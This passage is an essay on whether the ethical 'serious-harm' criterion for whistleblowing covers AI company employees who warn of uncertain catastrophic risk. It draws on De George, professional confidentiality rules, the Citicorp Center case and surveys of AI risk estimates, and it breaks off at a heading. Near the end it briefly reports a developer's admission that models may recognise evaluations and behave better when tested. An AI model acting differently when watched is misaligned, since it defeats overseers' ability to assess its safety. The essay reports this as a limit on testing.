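# The serious-harm criterion for whistleblowing and low-probability catastrophic risk from AI

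## What does the serious-harm criterion require?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organisation, usually by a current or former worker. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) defines it as the intentional disclosure of information about suspected illegal or unethical conduct. An employee can take such information to her managers, to an outside supervisory authority or, through the media, to the public. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) notes that going public raises the most ethical questions. Ethicists often hold that going public is wrong unless something justifies it. They commonly apply the serious-harm criterion, which allows a worker to expose her employer only if the employer's conduct will cause, or threatens, serious harm to other people.

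The model cases for the serious-harm criterion are defective products, such as a car that catches fire. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies present a different problem. Some insiders warn that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a comparable loss, but this has not happened and may never happen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a 2024 open letter in which several current and former employees of leading AI companies argued for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

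An employee of an AI developer may hold confidential information that bears on such a catastrophe. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a simple case in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw in a model, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The case is harder if the engineer knows only that the company cut its safety tests short, or that the system did something in testing that nobody can explain. Very many people could die if the worst happened, but she cannot honestly say that it will.

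### De George's conditions

The list of conditions that business ethicists usually start from is the work of the philosopher Richard De George, who drew his examples from the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle struck it from behind. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes the list as the field's standard framework. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the original wording, which De George offers as a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public with information about a product's safety if:

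1. the harm that the product will do is serious and considerable;
2. they make their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. getting no satisfaction there, they exhaust the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.

These three conditions give permission. For a moral obligation to go public, De George adds two more:

4. the engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
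5. she has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the threatened harm.

De George wrote about engineers, but the profession matters little. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) argues that engineers have the same responsibilities in these cases as any other employee in a relevantly similar position, which would include a machine-learning researcher or a member of a policy team.

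The two conditions for obligation look very hard to satisfy for an unprecedented catastrophe. An impartial observer would have to be convinced of the danger, and the employee would need strong evidence that her disclosure would prevent the catastrophe. It is more realistic to ask whether disclosure is permissible, and that depends heavily on the harm condition.

In that condition, De George writes of "the harm that will be done by the product". The phrase implies an existing product and a known harm. It fits a mass-produced car even when each car is unlikely to hurt anyone. Suppose a million cars have a faulty tank, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fire that kills one person. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, and if the fires are independent, the chance of a year without a death is about 1 in 22,000. An engineer who knows these figures can say that the car will kill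 people, even though she can't identify the victims in advance.

A catastrophe from AI has no fleet behind it. Suppose that releasing a certain system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single disaster that kills 10,000 people. The average is again ten deaths, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody dies. The engineer who said that this system *will* kill people would almost certainly be wrong. (Everyday AI harms, spread thinly over millions of users, are more like the car. They are not what the insiders' gravest warnings are about.)

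The word "will" is only limited evidence of what the criterion requires, though. De George himself writes of "threatened" harm in the last of his conditions, and people who restate his list have softened it further. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* refers to serious harm that the organisation does through its "product or policy", and then describes what the employee reports as a "threat of harm". Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* requires evidence that serious harm "may occur". Neither gives a reason for the change, but the difference between "will" and "may" matters a lot when the harm is an AI catastrophe. The addition of "policy" matters too, since a company can adopt a reckless policy long before it has a product that could hurt anyone.

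De George says that workers may go public *if* they meet his conditions, not *only if* they do. Taken literally, his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a disclosure that fails the harm condition might still be justified on some other ground. The serious-harm criterion makes the stronger claim that a disclosure is justified only if there is serious harm, actual or threatened. Michael Davis has separately criticized the harm condition, arguing that whistleblowers often prevent no harm at all.

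### Why the harm must be serious

A disclosure has drawbacks even when it is right, and the harm has to be big enough to outweigh them. The philosopher Sissela Bok gives the best-known account of these drawbacks in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980). She describes whistleblowers as sounding an alarm from inside their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. On her account, the act combines dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. The whistleblower openly disagrees with people who have authority over her, turns against her own side and blames someone.

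An AI employee's warning may contain more dissent than accusation, or the reverse. "This technology could kill millions of people" expresses dissent but accuses nobody in particular. "The company promised to run these tests and did not" is an accusation, and it will harm named colleagues if it turns out to be false or unimportant. Delmas doubts that accusation distinguishes whistleblowing from other ways of denouncing people, since ordinary informers also make accusations, but she agrees with Bok that dissent is essential.

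The breach of loyalty usually also breaks a promise, since employees agree to keep their employer's secrets. In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro add to this contractual duty a duty of loyalty to the organisation and to colleagues, who may not approve of the disclosure. Such duties are usually called *pro tanto*, meaning that they count against disclosure but stronger reasons can defeat them. Delmas finds it implausible that a free promise binds whatever its content, and she cites accounts of professional ethics on which the demands of a job carry moral weight only if the institution itself has some value.

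The weight of an employee's duty of loyalty is disputed. Ronald Duska replies that a company is not the kind of thing to which one can owe loyalty, according to Oxford University Press's summary of a chapter in a business-ethics textbook. If Duska is right, the harm doesn't have to outweigh loyalty, but it still has to outweigh the promise and the damage to people at the firm who did nothing wrong.

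Disclosing information about AI can itself cause harm, a problem the Pinto engineer did not face. *How to design an AI ethics board* notes that spreading highly sensitive information could be harmful, and details of how to make a model do something dangerous would be an example. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, lists unjustified disclosure of information as an example of harm, alongside injury and damage to property.

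Whether a harm is "serious" is better judged against the harm that disclosure would cause than against a fixed threshold. De George gives no number of deaths or dollars at which harm becomes serious, and no single number would work, because a confidential report that embarrasses two managers needs less justification than a publication that ruins a firm or gives a weapon to a stranger. Mass death outweighs any of these harms if the catastrophe is certain, but the comparison is harder when it is not, because disclosure does harm whether or not the catastrophe would have happened.

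### Size, probability, imminence and specificity

In ordinary speech, a "serious danger" may be a danger of something terrible, or one that is likely, close or well established. The serious-harm criterion is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish between four things that can vary separately. Size is how much harm there would be. Probability is how likely the harm is. Imminence is how soon the harm would occur, or how soon the last chance to prevent it would pass. Specificity is how precisely a warning identifies a particular danger, its source and how it would cause harm.

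A leaking fuel tank in a car already on sale and an AI system that its developer has not properly tested come out very differently:

| | Leaking fuel tank | Untested AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few deaths in each fire | Possibly mass death |
| Probability | Close to certain across a large fleet | Unknown, and perhaps very low |
| Imminence | The next crash could come today | Harm perhaps years away, though the last chance to prevent it may be the day of release |
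| Specificity | A known part, a known cause, a known kind of victim | Often no identified fault and no agreed way for the harm to come about |

The tank scores higher than the AI system on everything except the size of the harm, where it scores far lower. But the scores need not follow this pattern. If the same tank were in a prototype that would not reach the market for five years, the danger would be just as specific but no longer imminent. If the AI engineer had found a reproducible flaw and the release were next Tuesday, as in the simple version of her case, her warning would be specific and urgent, but the probability of a catastrophe would be as unclear as before.

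A detailed warning is often less likely to be true than a vague one, because every detail an employee adds (this model, this flaw, this attacker, this target) is one more thing that has to come true. "Something will go badly wrong with one of these systems one day" is vague and may well be probable. Probability and specificity are especially easy to confuse because detail makes a warning sound more likely. Specificity is still worth wanting in a disclosure because it gives people something to check and fix, but it doesn't measure how great the danger is.

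A US statute on public transport separates two parts of imminence, the nearness of the harm and the shortage of time to act. As reproduced on the US Department of Labor's page *National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA)*, it lets workers refuse dangerous work only if the hazard presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury *and* there is too little time to remove it in any other way. A leaking tank tends to meet both tests at once, but with an AI system the time to act may be almost gone long before the harm occurs.

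Some authors and professional bodies already accept whistleblowing without known harm. Kumar and Santoro define it as a disclosure about misconduct, or about violations of democratic procedure, that is "of immediate or even potential danger to the public interest". The ACM's code sets an even lower threshold. Under the rule reprinted in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (2018), computing professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and if their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to blow the whistle "to reduce potential harm". Many employees of AI developers are computing professionals, so the code fits their situation about as closely as a general code can.

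Neither text settles the matter. Kumar and Santoro's phrase is part of a definition, so it determines which acts count as whistleblowing, not which of them are right. The ACM code sets a very low threshold for the duty to report, but it says only that going outside the organization "may" be necessary, without indicating how large or how likely the potential harm must be.

Kumar and Santoro's reply to the political theorist Rahul Sagar is more useful for the AI case. Sagar, writing about leaks of national-security secrets, argues that a leaker never sees the whole context and cannot foresee every consequence, and that someone with too little information to account for unintended consequences is not justified in leaking. Kumar and Santoro concede that partial information affects the choice, but reply that this is true of every choice under uncertainty, so by Sagar's standard no potential whistleblower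 could ever judge a disclosure appropriate. They think one should accept that the information is imperfect and ask whether the whistleblower's reasons are strong enough to outweigh that limitation.

The reply is sound within limits, and it helps the AI employee because it doesn't require her to be certain before she speaks. But the overriding reasons Kumar and Santoro mention are evidence of a crime or of a gross violation of a right. In those cases only the consequences of the *leak* are uncertain, not the wrong it exposes, whereas the AI employee may be uncertain about both.

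### Moral justification and legal protection

Whether a disclosure is morally justified is a separate question from whether the law protects the person who makes it. Legal protection means that the law forbids the employer to retaliate, for instance by firing the whistleblower. Delmas gives two cases in which whistleblowers' treatment did not match their conduct. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, filed two official protests about the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and then leaked information about it to a newspaper, but nobody sued him. Thomas Drake was, by Delmas's account, one of four whistleblowers at the National Security Agency who kept to internal and lawful channels, yet the Department of Justice prosecuted him.

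The law can protect whistleblowers in cases where morality would not support them. One US provision that Kumar and Santoro quote covers reports of a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation", even if the violation harms nobody. But the law can also protect much less than morality would support, and this leaves AI employees badly placed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may clearly pose a risk without breaking any existing law. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) envisage a whistleblower programme that uncovers noncompliance with AI regulations, which leaves out dangers that no regulation covers. Where a statute instead requires a "substantial and specific danger", *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns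 that such a danger may be difficult to prove for AI, because experts disagree about the risks and can rarely foresee their nature or timing.

Lawmakers set the legal threshold for serious harm so that courts can apply it and so that it works for thousands of employees, some of them mistaken or malicious. An employee deciding what she ought to do doesn't have those constraints. She can give weight to a danger that she could never prove to a judge, but she has nobody to correct her if she is wrong.

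As a moral condition, the serious-harm criterion can be read in at least four ways. On the strict reading, the harm must be more likely than not. On the expected-harm reading, a risk meets the criterion when the probability of the harm multiplied by its size is large enough, however low the probability. On the precautionary reading, a credible threat of catastrophic or irreversible harm is enough, even if nobody can reliably estimate its probability. On the risk-as-wrong reading, a company meets the criterion by exposing people to a serious risk without justification, whether or not harm follows.

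## Must the harm be imminent?

De George's conditions do not mention timing. A product that will kill people in ten years meets his harm condition just as one that will kill them tomorrow does. By contrast, *Confidentiality and its limits*, a chapter in a textbook on professional ethics, lets professionals break a client's confidence only if the threat is serious, credible, clear and imminent. Some whistleblower laws also give weight to how soon the harm would come. Many warnings of an AI catastrophe would fail a requirement of imminence, however probable the catastrophe, because the harm they describe may be years away.

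There are three main reasons to require that the harm be imminent: distant harm leaves time for other remedies, forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they are made, and emergencies excuse acts that would otherwise be wrong. Each reason has some merit, but all three are less convincing when a danger can become irreversible before anyone can see it.

### Reasons to wait

If a harm is five years off, an employee can complain to her manager, then to the board, then to a regulator, and still have years left. Publishing her employer's secrets today would break a promise she might have been able to keep. But whether she can wait depends on how much time is left to act, and the date of the harm is only a rough guide to that.

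In an example from the legal scholar Paul Robinson, a ship's crew discovers a slow leak soon after leaving port, and the captain unreasonably refuses to turn back. The ship won't sink for two days, but by then it will be too far out to reach land. If the crew had to wait until sinking was imminent, a mutiny would come too late to help.

AI developers can create the same situation. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies. If someone uses the model two years later to help build a weapon, the last chance to keep the model from them was before publication, when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

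The argument about forecasts is stronger, because predictions usually get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Within ten years the company may fix the fault, a regulator may step in, or the product may fail commercially. An employee who waits may learn that she was mistaken and be glad she kept quiet.

A harm's distance in time is only a proxy for its uncertainty. Dorf (2001), in *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers’ Competing Obligations*, imagines a company that spills plutonium in an open field and refuses to clean it up. The contamination may take years to come to light, but deaths are still reasonably certain. A threatened harm can also be immediate but very unlikely, as when a drunk shouts that he will kill everyone in the bar. If an employee has direct evidence of how probable a harm is, she should use that instead of the harm's distance. Discounting her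 warning for both would count the same uncertainty twice.

Waiting also helps only if the new information arrives in time to act on it. An employee who expects the results of a decisive safety test next month, with the release six months away, should normally wait for them. But if the first clear sign of danger would be the catastrophe itself, she won't learn anything by waiting that she can act on.

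*Confidentiality and its limits* describes a student who has forgotten to take medicine he needs on a strict schedule. His roommate asks the college registrar whether he is in a certain class that afternoon. Student records are normally confidential, but the registrar may answer because an impending emergency suspends the duty of confidentiality.

An emergency can *excuse* a bad choice, because people don't much blame someone for what she did in ten seconds of fright. An AI employee who has thought about her disclosure for months has no such excuse. The registrar doesn't need one, since on the textbook's account he is justified and does nothing wrong. His justification depends more on what alternatives he has than on how soon the harm would come. The textbook counts a threat as imminent when the professional has too little time to look for another way out, and by that definition Robinson's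 crew could claim an imminent threat on the first day of the voyage.

Emergencies are also short, which keeps the exception small. If slow dangers count too, a whole industry's secrets could be open to disclosure for decades, and people may become less frank. Dorf reports a similar worry among lawyers, that clients who can't rely on secrecy will avoid legal advice and then break laws they would otherwise have obeyed. An AI company might stop writing its safety concerns down, or keep its more worried employees out of meetings. Dorf notes that neither side of the lawyers' dispute offered evidence of how clients behave, so the prediction deserves only modest weight.

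### The last good opportunity

The obvious alternative is to require that the last good opportunity to prevent the harm be near, no matter when the harm would occur. An opportunity is "good" if it has a reasonable chance of success and acceptable downsides. Robinson's crew might still have a desperate option on the second day, such as taking to lifeboats in a storm, but their last good opportunity is to turn back on the first day.

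This gives an employee a deadline that she can sometimes work out. Suppose her company will publish a model's weights on 1 December, and a regulator would need six weeks to investigate a complaint and intervene. Her last good opportunity is then about 20 October, even if the feared catastrophe would not come until years later. That date is earlier if she needs time to raise the matter inside the company first.

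Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about the same question in self-defence. They usually distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to begin, from preventive force, used against a threat that is still developing. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, gave the classic statement of the strict view after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks this is too narrow. He would allow a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk.

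Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad is hard to fit within Walzer's standard. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, and the harm was at least years away. But the reactor was not yet running, and the Israeli government argued that an attack after start-up could spread radioactive fallout over the city. The chance to prevent the harm with tolerable risk to civilians was about to disappear. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

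The problem with this kind of argument is that a government can make it at almost any time. Waiting nearly always makes prevention a little harder, so anyone who fears a growing rival can say that it is better to act this year than next. Similarly, an AI employee who believes that the whole industry is racing towards disaster could call every month the last chance to speak, although at most one of those claims can be true.

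A partial answer is to ask the employee to identify a closing event, which is something due at a roughly known time that will make prevention much harder. Examples include the publication of a model's weights and the deletion of test records that a regulator would need. She should also be able to explain why acting later would fail. An employee who can say only that things are getting worse should generally keep trying other remedies.

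But the start-up of Osirak was a closing event too, and it didn't settle whether the raid was right. A deadline affects when to act if the danger is real, but it isn't evidence of the danger. Observers could accept that the chance to act was disappearing and still doubt that Iraq would have built a bomb, let alone used it.

A state that bombs a reactor too early kills people who might never have harmed anyone. A regulator who gets a mistaken warning can investigate and drop it, although the accused employees may suffer in the meantime. This suggests that the imminence requirement should be less strict for disclosure than for an attack. Disclosure is more like an attack when the employee publishes technical details that could help someone do harm, since she can't take them back.

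### What lawyers, therapists and doctors may disclose

Professional confidentiality rules offer a more direct comparison because they define when people may break a promise of secrecy to protect others. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules for lawyers, which US states adopt in varying forms. Its old Rule 1.6 let a lawyer reveal a client's confidences to prevent a crime that she believed likely to result in "imminent death or substantial bodily harm". ABA delegates voted in August 2001 to drop "imminent". *Disclosing the Danger* (Flatt, 2020) dates the change to the 2002 rules and gives the current wording, which lets a lawyer disclose what she reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The rule also no longer requires that the client be committing a crime.

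In an example from an official comment on the rule, a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if anyone who drinks the water faces a "present and substantial risk" of a deadly or disabling disease and disclosure is needed to end the danger or keep more people from falling ill. According to Flatt, the ABA chose the new wording to cover a present and substantial threat of future injury.

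So the rule doesn't require the harm to happen soon, but it still requires a fairly high probability of harm. The comment asks only for a substantial *risk* to a person who drinks the water, but this doesn't lower the standard, because a town has many drinkers. If 400 people each run an independent 1% risk of a fatal disease, the chance that at least one of them gets it is about 98%. The toxic waste is therefore more like the car with the faulty tank than like a one-off AI disaster. An AI employee can use the example to argue that slow harm counts, but it doesn't support counting improbable harm.

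Courts had already interpreted "imminent" broadly in hazardous waste cases. Flatt cites a 1981 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court found a badly sited waste facility to be an imminent threat to public health, even though it was unclear when or whether the harm would occur. Other courts have held that harm can be unlikely in the short term but highly likely in the long term. Flatt concludes that imminence in these cases depends on how likely the harm is, rather than how soon it would occur.

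A rule that doesn't require harm to be imminent can apply very broadly. Flatt argues that the lawyers' exception could cover greenhouse-gas emissions. He divides annual emissions by an estimate of annual deaths from climate change and gets roughly one death for every 130,000 tons. By this crude measure, which he says comes with many caveats, one year's emissions from a large coal plant in Georgia caused about 190 deaths, while an average car would have to run for some 22,000 years to cause one. He finds no natural cut-off between these cases and proposes a practical threshold that would cover only major sources. When he wrote, no state supreme court had applied the rule to emissions.

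California therapists' duty to protect people their patients might harm came from a lawsuit over a murder. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist told the police, who detained the man and let him go. He killed Tarasoff after she returned from a summer away, and her family sued. As *Confidentiality and its limits* recounts, the California court ruled in 1974 that therapists must warn a likely victim, and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty to protect, which telling the police might satisfy.

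The 1976 Tarasoff ruling applies when a patient presents a "serious danger of violence" to someone else. It sets no time limit, and one would have been awkward in this case because Tarasoff was away and the attack was still months off. The court didn't require a numerical probability either. Mental health professionals objected that they can seldom predict accurately what a patient will do. But the threat was that a patient meant to kill a particular woman, and few warnings about AI are nearly that specific.

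The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, has the most permissive standard. Its guidance allows a doctor to disclose information without consent, in the public interest, if withholding it may expose others to a risk of death or serious harm. The benefits of disclosure must outweigh both the patient's and the public's interest in confidentiality. A typical case is a patient who keeps driving against medical advice. He will probably hurt nobody on any one trip, but if the doctor can't persuade him to stop, she should tell the licensing agency.

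| | Probability | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| US lawyers (ABA Model Rule 1.6) | "Reasonably certain" death or substantial bodily harm | May be much later |
| California therapists (*Tarasoff*, 1976) | "Serious danger" of violence | No fixed limit |
| UK doctors (GMC) | A risk of death or serious harm, weighed against confidentiality | No fixed limit |
| General rule in *Confidentiality and its limits* | High, "approaching certainty" | Little or no time for alternatives |

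Only the textbook's general rule requires the harm to be imminent, and it defines imminence by the lack of alternatives. The standards differ far more on how probable the harm must be. An AI employee with evidence of a 1% risk of catastrophe would have a case for disclosure under wording like the GMC's, but almost no case under the ABA's.

These rules are for professionals with clients or patients, and an engineer at an AI company has neither. If anything, this makes her promise of confidentiality easier to override. *Confidentiality and its limits* finds no strong reason to think that organisations have as much right to keep secrets as individuals have to privacy. A company that hides a failed safety test has a weaker claim to secrecy than a patient who tells his doctor things because he needs treatment.

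### The Citicorp Center

Engineering students often study the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that opened in October 1977, as an example of hidden danger. A church occupied one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the tower's columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. In 1978, after a student's question, he revisited his calculations for diagonal winds.

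*This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse* (Holland, 2025) describes the main problems that alarmed LeMessurier. Diagonal winds raised the stress in half of the bracing by 40%, and the builders had bolted the joints instead of welding them. LeMessurier now thought that each joint needed 14 bolts, but each had only four. He believed that if one critical joint failed, the whole tower would come down and kill thousands of people. He later recalled that nothing was visibly wrong: "There's no cracks; the building behaves itself perfectly."

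The story stayed largely out of public view until *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern 1995) appeared in the *New Yorker*. According to an excerpt on Longreads, LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to tear the joint apart had a 1 in 16 chance of striking in any year. With the tower's damper working, a 400-ton concrete block that slid against the building's sway, the chance fell to 1 in 55 (Holland gives 1 in 50). But the damper ran on electricity, which a major storm might cut off.

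At an annual risk of 1 in 16, the chance of at least one such storm in ten years is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%, if the years are independent. With the damper always working, it is about 17%. LeMessurier later wrote of a 100% probability of collapse by the end of the century, but by his own figures the probability over the 22 years to 2000 was about 76% without the damper and 33% with it.

Whether the collapse was "imminent" depends on the period considered. Averaged over the year, the chance of a storm strong enough to topple the building was roughly 1 in 800 in any given week, so on most days an observer could truthfully have said that nothing was about to happen. Over the life of the building, a collapse was more likely than not if the damper could not be relied on. The last-opportunity reading handles the case better because the repairs would take about two months, the hurricane season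 had begun, and a storm would give too little warning to finish the work.

LeMessurier told his colleagues, the bank and city officials, but not the public. Welders strengthened the joints at night, while office workers continued to use the building during the day. The engineers hired weather forecasters and drew up secret evacuation plans. On 1 September, when the work was still unfinished, Hurricane Ella was heading for the city, but it then turned away. A newspaper strike helped keep the matter quiet.

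The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2007) applied the first canon of the engineers' code to LeMessurier's case. Under that canon, engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". LeMessurier could act on that without a public disclosure because the bank agreed to the repairs. If the bank had refused, the case for telling the people in the tower would have been very strong, even though the collapse might have been decades away. Even with the bank's cooperation, the secrecy left them no chance to decide whether to stay in a building that its own engineer thought unsafe in a storm.

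The danger may never have been as great as he believed. *Blown Away*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports a later analysis by the agency's engineers. The original wind-tunnel tests are still confidential, so the engineers used data from a skyscraper of similar proportions. They calculated that if the tower was safe against winds striking its faces, it was also safe against diagonal winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded. On that analysis, the repairs were unnecessary. The underlying technical paper is *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, by Park, Duthinh and colleagues. Engineers Ireland's *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* notes that the researchers cautioned that they had not accounted for neighbouring buildings or the tower's exact shape. Their result is a good reason to doubt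 the 1 in 16 figure, but it does not prove that the building was safe.

An engineer can be justified in raising an alarm that turns out to be false, because she has to act on the evidence she has. NIST argues, however, that the designers' own measurements from the 1970s should have led them to the same conclusion at the time. LeMessurier did consult other experts in 1978, and he took further wind-tunnel work to show that the danger was greater. But Engineers Ireland points out that he never released the internal report or the tests, so outsiders could not check his reasoning.

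The best thing about a distant danger is probably that there is time for checking. LeMessurier had only weeks before the worst of the storm season. An employee of an AI company that will release a model in six months has longer, and she should spend part of that time getting someone competent to look for mistakes in her argument.

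## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe the way William LeMessurier could calculate the danger to the Citicorp tower, using wind records for New York and a model of the stress on each joint. There are no earlier AI catastrophes to count, and researchers have no agreed model of how one would happen. The published figures are the opinions of researchers, forecasters and AI company employees, and they range from below 0.01% to 99.9%.

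An employee who wants to cite one of these figures has to check what it measures. Some cover only human extinction, while others include disasters that might kill nobody. Hardly any address a single company's conduct, which is what she would be disclosing.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its general question about the worst outcomes is how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. For this wording, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a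 mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

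AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so it would be misleading to say they believe it is 10%. Some gave very high numbers, which pulled the mean well above the median, and answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The question also combines two outcomes, so a world in which everyone survives but humans have permanently lost control of their future would count as a yes. Many people would call that a serious harm, but it isn't mass death, and the survey doesn't show how respondents divided their probability between the two.

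The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks its regular panel of AI experts the narrower question of how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years (over 800 million deaths at today's population). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

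Getting an overall probability from these answers requires deciding how likely each scenario is. A person who thinks the two are equally likely, and ignores everything in between, would get 6% by 2100. Someone who is confident that progress will be slow would get little more than 2%. So people who accept the same forecasts can still disagree about the danger because they disagree about how fast the technology will improve.

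Estimates are much higher for much smaller disasters. FRI also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record on short-run predictions) gave it 70%. Members of the public gave it 35%. By the experts' estimates, harm of this size from AI is more likely than not, but few of the insiders' gravest warnings are about an event that kills 50 people.

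Estimates can also use a low threshold for "catastrophic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. Although this looks far more alarming than FRI's figures, the study's examples of catastrophic outcomes are more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a cyberattack could cause such losses without killing anyone.

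An older exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, shows how hard it is to resolve such disagreements by discussion. Its 169 forecasters included superforecasters and experts on particular risks. They had incentives to forecast well and explain their views persuasively, and several rounds in which to change their minds. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that their beliefs hardly converged. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares their answers with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 16% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100. Ord's figure was 16 times the superforecasters' and about 2.5 times the experts', which implies estimates of roughly 1% and 6%. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause.

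| Who and when | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | No date given | 10% |
| FRI's experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| FRI's experts, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
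| Risk experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, from any cause | 2100 | About 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, from any cause | 2100 | About 1% |

### What insiders say

Few employees of the leading developers appear in the AI Impacts survey. Its organisers think such researchers are probably underrepresented because their companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its sample. Interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the non-profit Palisade Research published on the site frominside.ai in September 2026, partly fill the gap. According to a Czech report on the series, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high.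 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss.

Insiders also attach different conditions to their estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a statement in which Irving set no time limit. It also mentions a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that he thinks the chance that AI kills everyone is over 10% "within the next decade". TechSpot adds that Hubinger considers the risk from *current* models low. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he fears could arise once AI systems improve themselves. An employee would therefore be misusing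 his 10% figure by quoting it in a complaint about a model already on sale.

These people have seen unreleased systems and internal test results, so they may know things that survey respondents don't. But Palisade says in its FAQ that its sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more willing to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. People who already fear AI are also more likely to choose safety work. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her too, since an AI lab pays her salary.

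Anthropic has given a similar warning as a company, telling investors in its public filing for a stock-market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). This is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Companies about to list their shares commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS. A company can also list a danger without thinking it likely.

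Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports a more specific admission in an earlier version of the prospectus, where Anthropic said that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" significantly limits its ability to assess safety. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than it would afterwards. This is a reason to give less weight to a good test result, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's models are dangerous. It also means that an Anthropic employee doesn't have to break a promise to tell people that the tests are imperfect, because the company has already said so in a document for investors.

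### Why sceptics give lower numbers

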